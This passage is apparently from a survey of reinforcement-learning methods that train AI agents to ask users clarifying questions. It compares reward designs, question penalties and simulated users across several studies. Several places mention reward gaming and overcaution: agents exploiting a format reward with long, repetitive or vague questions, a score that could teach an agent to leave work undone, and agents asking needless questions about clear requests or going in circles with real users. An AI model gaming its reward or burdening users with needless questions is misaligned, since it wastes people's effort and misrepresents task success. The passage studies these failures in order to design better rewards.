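In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to handle requests such as booking a restaurant. At each step, the model was rewarded for using the right format, which includes a marked clarifying question, and for the quality of the question as rated by another model. The reward did not depend on whether the model completed the task. Its success rate still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training on pairs of good and bad conversations, a simpler method, reached 45.7%, so the gain may come more from the training data than from RL.

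Those data contain only requests that need clarifying, and a reply with a question gets more format credit than one without. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize excessive questions, and that in other settings a model could exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones. The shorter conversations suggest this didn't happen in their test.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes CIGAsk, which measures how much the user's answer changes the outcome. A frozen copy of a language model estimates the probability of the correct final answer twice, once with the user's reply in view and once with the reply removed. The model in training earns

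0.3 × (log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it))

with the difference capped at 2.0 and floored at −0.5. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the question earns 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. One test question asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. "Could you provide more context?" brings only a restatement of the request and earns little. "Which period are you asking about?" brings the year.

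CIGAsk also adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, subtracts 0.3 for not asking about one, and subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports what happens without each part, on financial questions:

| Reward during training | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
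| Correct answer and value of the reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The setup in the first row is the closest to adding a user to a SWE-bench-style environment and changing nothing else. The model could ask, the user would answer, and a correct answer earned full credit, yet the model asked questions on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. Before RL it had never asked in tests, which fits the earlier argument that reward has little effect on behaviour the model hardly ever tries. The ambiguity bonus solves this by penalizing the model for not asking, but it needs a label on every training task that says whether the request is ambiguous. A developer who shortens issues on purpose already has those labels.

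*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools on behalf of a simulated customer. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter model watches the agent and decides whether to ask the customer a question. If it asks, its reward is the increase in its own estimated probability of the customer's true goal. If it doesn't ask, its reward is zero.

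| Model that asks the questions | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Trained on a judge's rating of each question | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |

Training cut the number of questions by more than two thirds and turned a small loss in task completion into a small gain. Rating questions on how good they sound, as SpeakRL partly does, gave worse results here than not asking at all. The test had 165 tasks, so each difference in completion amounts to a few tasks.

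The two information-gain methods differ in which model estimates the gain. Deng and colleagues use the model in training, arguing that the reward should reflect what that model itself is unsure about. When CIGAsk was tested this way, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, which the paper attributes to the reward shifting as the model changes. The two methods' tasks differ too much for these results to show which choice is better.

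### Imitating an ideal questioner

*When to Ask, When to Answer* uses shopping dialogues in which a customer mentions "that jacket" and several jackets match. Because the researchers know which item the customer means, they can compute the best sequence of questions for each conversation. A model trained to imitate those sequences asked questions in every ambiguous case and never in a clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time.

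RL started from the imitation-trained model and mostly made it worse. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question asked. Imitation alone averaged 0.938, while the GRPO run in which the model stopped asking a second question ended at 0.881.

A likely reason for that loss is that only about 9% of the training conversations needed more than one question, so the model had little chance to learn what a second one was worth. GRPO may have made this worse by giving equal credit to every step in an attempt. The penalty for asking doesn't explain the loss, because with two jackets still possible, a guess is worth 0 on average and another question is worth 0.9.

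*When to Ask, When to Answer* avoids the problem by freezing the imitation model and training a small add-on that only chooses between asking and answering. This version earned an average reward of 0.940, with nearly identical results in all five runs. That is no real improvement on imitation, but training the add-on doesn't require knowing the ideal choice at each step.

Imitation worked much less well for software. CLARITI began by copying questions built from the details removed from each issue, and the coding agent then solved only 24.2% of tasks, against 22.4% with no questions. The shopping dialogue is much simpler than a vague software request, because nobody can list every possible reading of the request. In the shopping dialogue, the model sees a list of the possible items, so it knows not to ask when the list has only one, and the scripted customer always answers exactly.

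### Putting a price on questions

An agent with a helpful user tends to ask too many questions if asking carries no penalty. Sun and colleagues tested this in preliminary experiments that varied only how questions were scored. They used their own classification of which questions were useful.

| Points for questions | Questions asked | Useful questions | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
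| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and the 0.05 bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

Without a penalty for asking, the agent asked nearly six times as many questions as it did with penalties alone, and about half were useless. The version that kept the reward for preferences but had no penalty for questions also found slightly fewer of the right functions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking many poor questions and neglecting the ones that mattered. The small bonus offsets the penalties, which alone can make an agent too reluctant to ask.

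This seems to contradict CIGAsk's result, where the model trained with the correct-answer reward hardly asked at all. A likely explanation is that Seed-OSS-36B already asked questions on about half of the shortened issues before training, so the reward had plenty of questions to reinforce.

The projects price a question in quite different ways:

| Method | Cost of a poor or needless question |
|---|---|
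| Sun's agent | 0.1 if the user can't answer, 0.5 if the user has to do work |
| CLARITI | No fixed price, but each poor question lowers the average score of the set |
| SpeakRL | None for asking too often |
| CIGAsk | 0.3 for asking about a clear request |
| Information gain on τ-Bench | Nothing gained if the answer reveals nothing, a loss if it misleads |
| Shopping dialogue | 0.1 for every question |

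A flat penalty is simple, but it treats a quick confirmation the same as a request to debug something. Sun's scale better reflects how much each question would bother a user. In the earlier customer-record example, asking raised the chance of success by 0.4, so an agent would ask at a penalty of 0.1 and guess at a penalty of 0.5. The 0.5 penalty pushes it to read the code itself before asking. Sun and colleagues chose these numbers by trial and error, and a different kind of user might justify others.

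CIGAsk still asked too many questions despite its penalty for asking. It asked for clarification on about 26% of clear requests, and about 84% of the requests in its dataset are clear. If the test set has the same mix, around 60% of its questions were about requests that were already clear. Cursor's reward for Composer also encouraged too many questions, in that case to real users.

Some people who worked with Sun's agent complained that it asked too many questions or overly general ones, and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked them more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, although it had asked hardly any in simulation. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to the simulated user misjudging what real people find tiring.

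### Why most environments still have no user

An agent trained with a simulated user that behaves unlike a real one learns the wrong habits. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) measured how much simulated users of coding agents differ from the people they imitate. They compared four designs using 89 recorded sessions from SWE-Together and SWE-chat. One design simply has the user's goals in its prompt, and two come from the benchmarks SWE-Interact and SWE-Together. The fourth is their own, also called SWE-WhatIf, and it tracks what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to make each request.

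A language model then labelled the errors in replays of the sessions with new agents. The table gives the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

| Simulated user | Raised a request too early | Asked for extra work | Went along passively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the prompt | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% |
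| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% |

A simulated user that raises everything at once leaves the agent little to ask. A passive one tells the agent to carry on, similar to the fixed reply that OpenHands uses on SWE-bench. Kim and colleagues also ran each session with two agents, one that avoided the actions the real user had objected to and one that repeated them. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided them came out ahead 66% of the time. With the other three designs, the figure was 51% to 56%, which is not statistically different from chance. A training reward based on one of those three would barely favour the agent that real users would prefer.

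Kim and colleagues only evaluated models and did not train any, but their score could become a reward. It multiplies the share of goals achieved by (*n*_real + 1) / (*n*_sim + 1), where each *n* counts the user's messages after the opening request, so it falls as the simulated user sends more messages relative to the real one. Suppose the real user sent five further messages. An agent that achieves half the goals with two gets 0.5 × 6/3 = 1, the same as one that achieves all of them with five. That seems too generous for training, because an agent could learn to leave work undone to save the user a few messages.

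If a simulated user reveals the whole task after any question, the agent can earn the reward by asking something as vague as "Can you tell me more?" Deng and colleagues replaced τ-Bench's usual customer with a strict one that gives information only in reply to a specific and relevant question. The risk is greater when the simulated user knows the solution. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gave its simulated user the reference solution as well as the issue, and in one published conversation the user's opening message named the file and the functions to inspect.

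SWE-DIVE tries to make the simulated user realistic by giving it one of three roles that researchers observed in SWE-chat sessions. In addition to the expert nitpicker, there is the vague requester, who leaves most decisions to the agent, and the mind changer, who reverses direction partway through. Another model checks each message before the agent sees it and sends it back if it strays from the task or the role.

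In an Astropy task, the agent's first change matched the known one-line fix. The simulated user, playing a vague requester, then asked whether it covered every case. The agent rewrote much of the file and broke ten tests that had been passing, and the user replied that it looked fine. People sometimes doubt correct work, so the question may be realistic. In training, however, the agent would score zero because of a doubt the simulator made up.

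Brehme and colleagues have tried only 11 tasks so far. With a simulated user, the agent solved three or four of them, depending on the role, and broke previously passing tests in four or five. With the ordinary issue, it solved three and broke such tests in two. They have not yet compared the simulated conversations with recordings of real users other than those they used to design the roles.

Every question adds computing time, because another model has to reply and often a further call is needed to score it. If an agent asked 1.2 questions per episode, as Sun's did at the end of training, a batch of 512 episodes like NVIDIA's would need about 600 replies. That is little computation next to 512 coding attempts of up to 100 steps each. More computing time goes to having the agent attempt enough unclear tasks, with and without a question, for the difference in reward to show. This is why Sun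 and colleagues trained on naming functions and Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained on the questions alone.

A simulated user makes rewards noisier because, unlike tests, it doesn't give the same result every time. Sun and colleagues tested their finished agent with five different models as the user. Its score for finding functions varied little, from 54.7 to 58.1. But the share of low-effort sessions ranged from 75% with GPT-4o to 89% with GPT-5, because the model that plays the user also rates how tiring each question is. Changing the simulator could therefore alter the reward for the same behaviour by more than many training runs gain.

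### Keeping benchmark scores

Developers who compare models by SWE-bench score have another reason to leave the simulated user out of training. If training with a user lowers the score even slightly, the published results show the drop but not the improvement in the model's questions.

Of the two software projects, only Sun's checked for this. On the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with their original text, the success rate fell from 55.8% before training to about 53% after, a difference of about three tasks, which is small enough to be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated user, because the agent had trained on naming functions and not on repairs, and that alone could have reduced its skill at fixing code.

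When it had to answer directly, CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the original model on two sets of general-knowledge questions (56.2 against 54.0 and 25.9 against 25.1). When it was free to ask, it asked on 5.6% of the first set and 9.4% of the second. These are short factual questions, so the results are weak evidence of whether a coding agent would keep its skill over a hundred steps.

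CLARITI avoids the problem by not changing the coding agent's weights. A developer could switch it off for a benchmark and lose nothing. But its test used only shortened issues, so the results don't show how often CLARITI would interrupt a user who had written a complete one.
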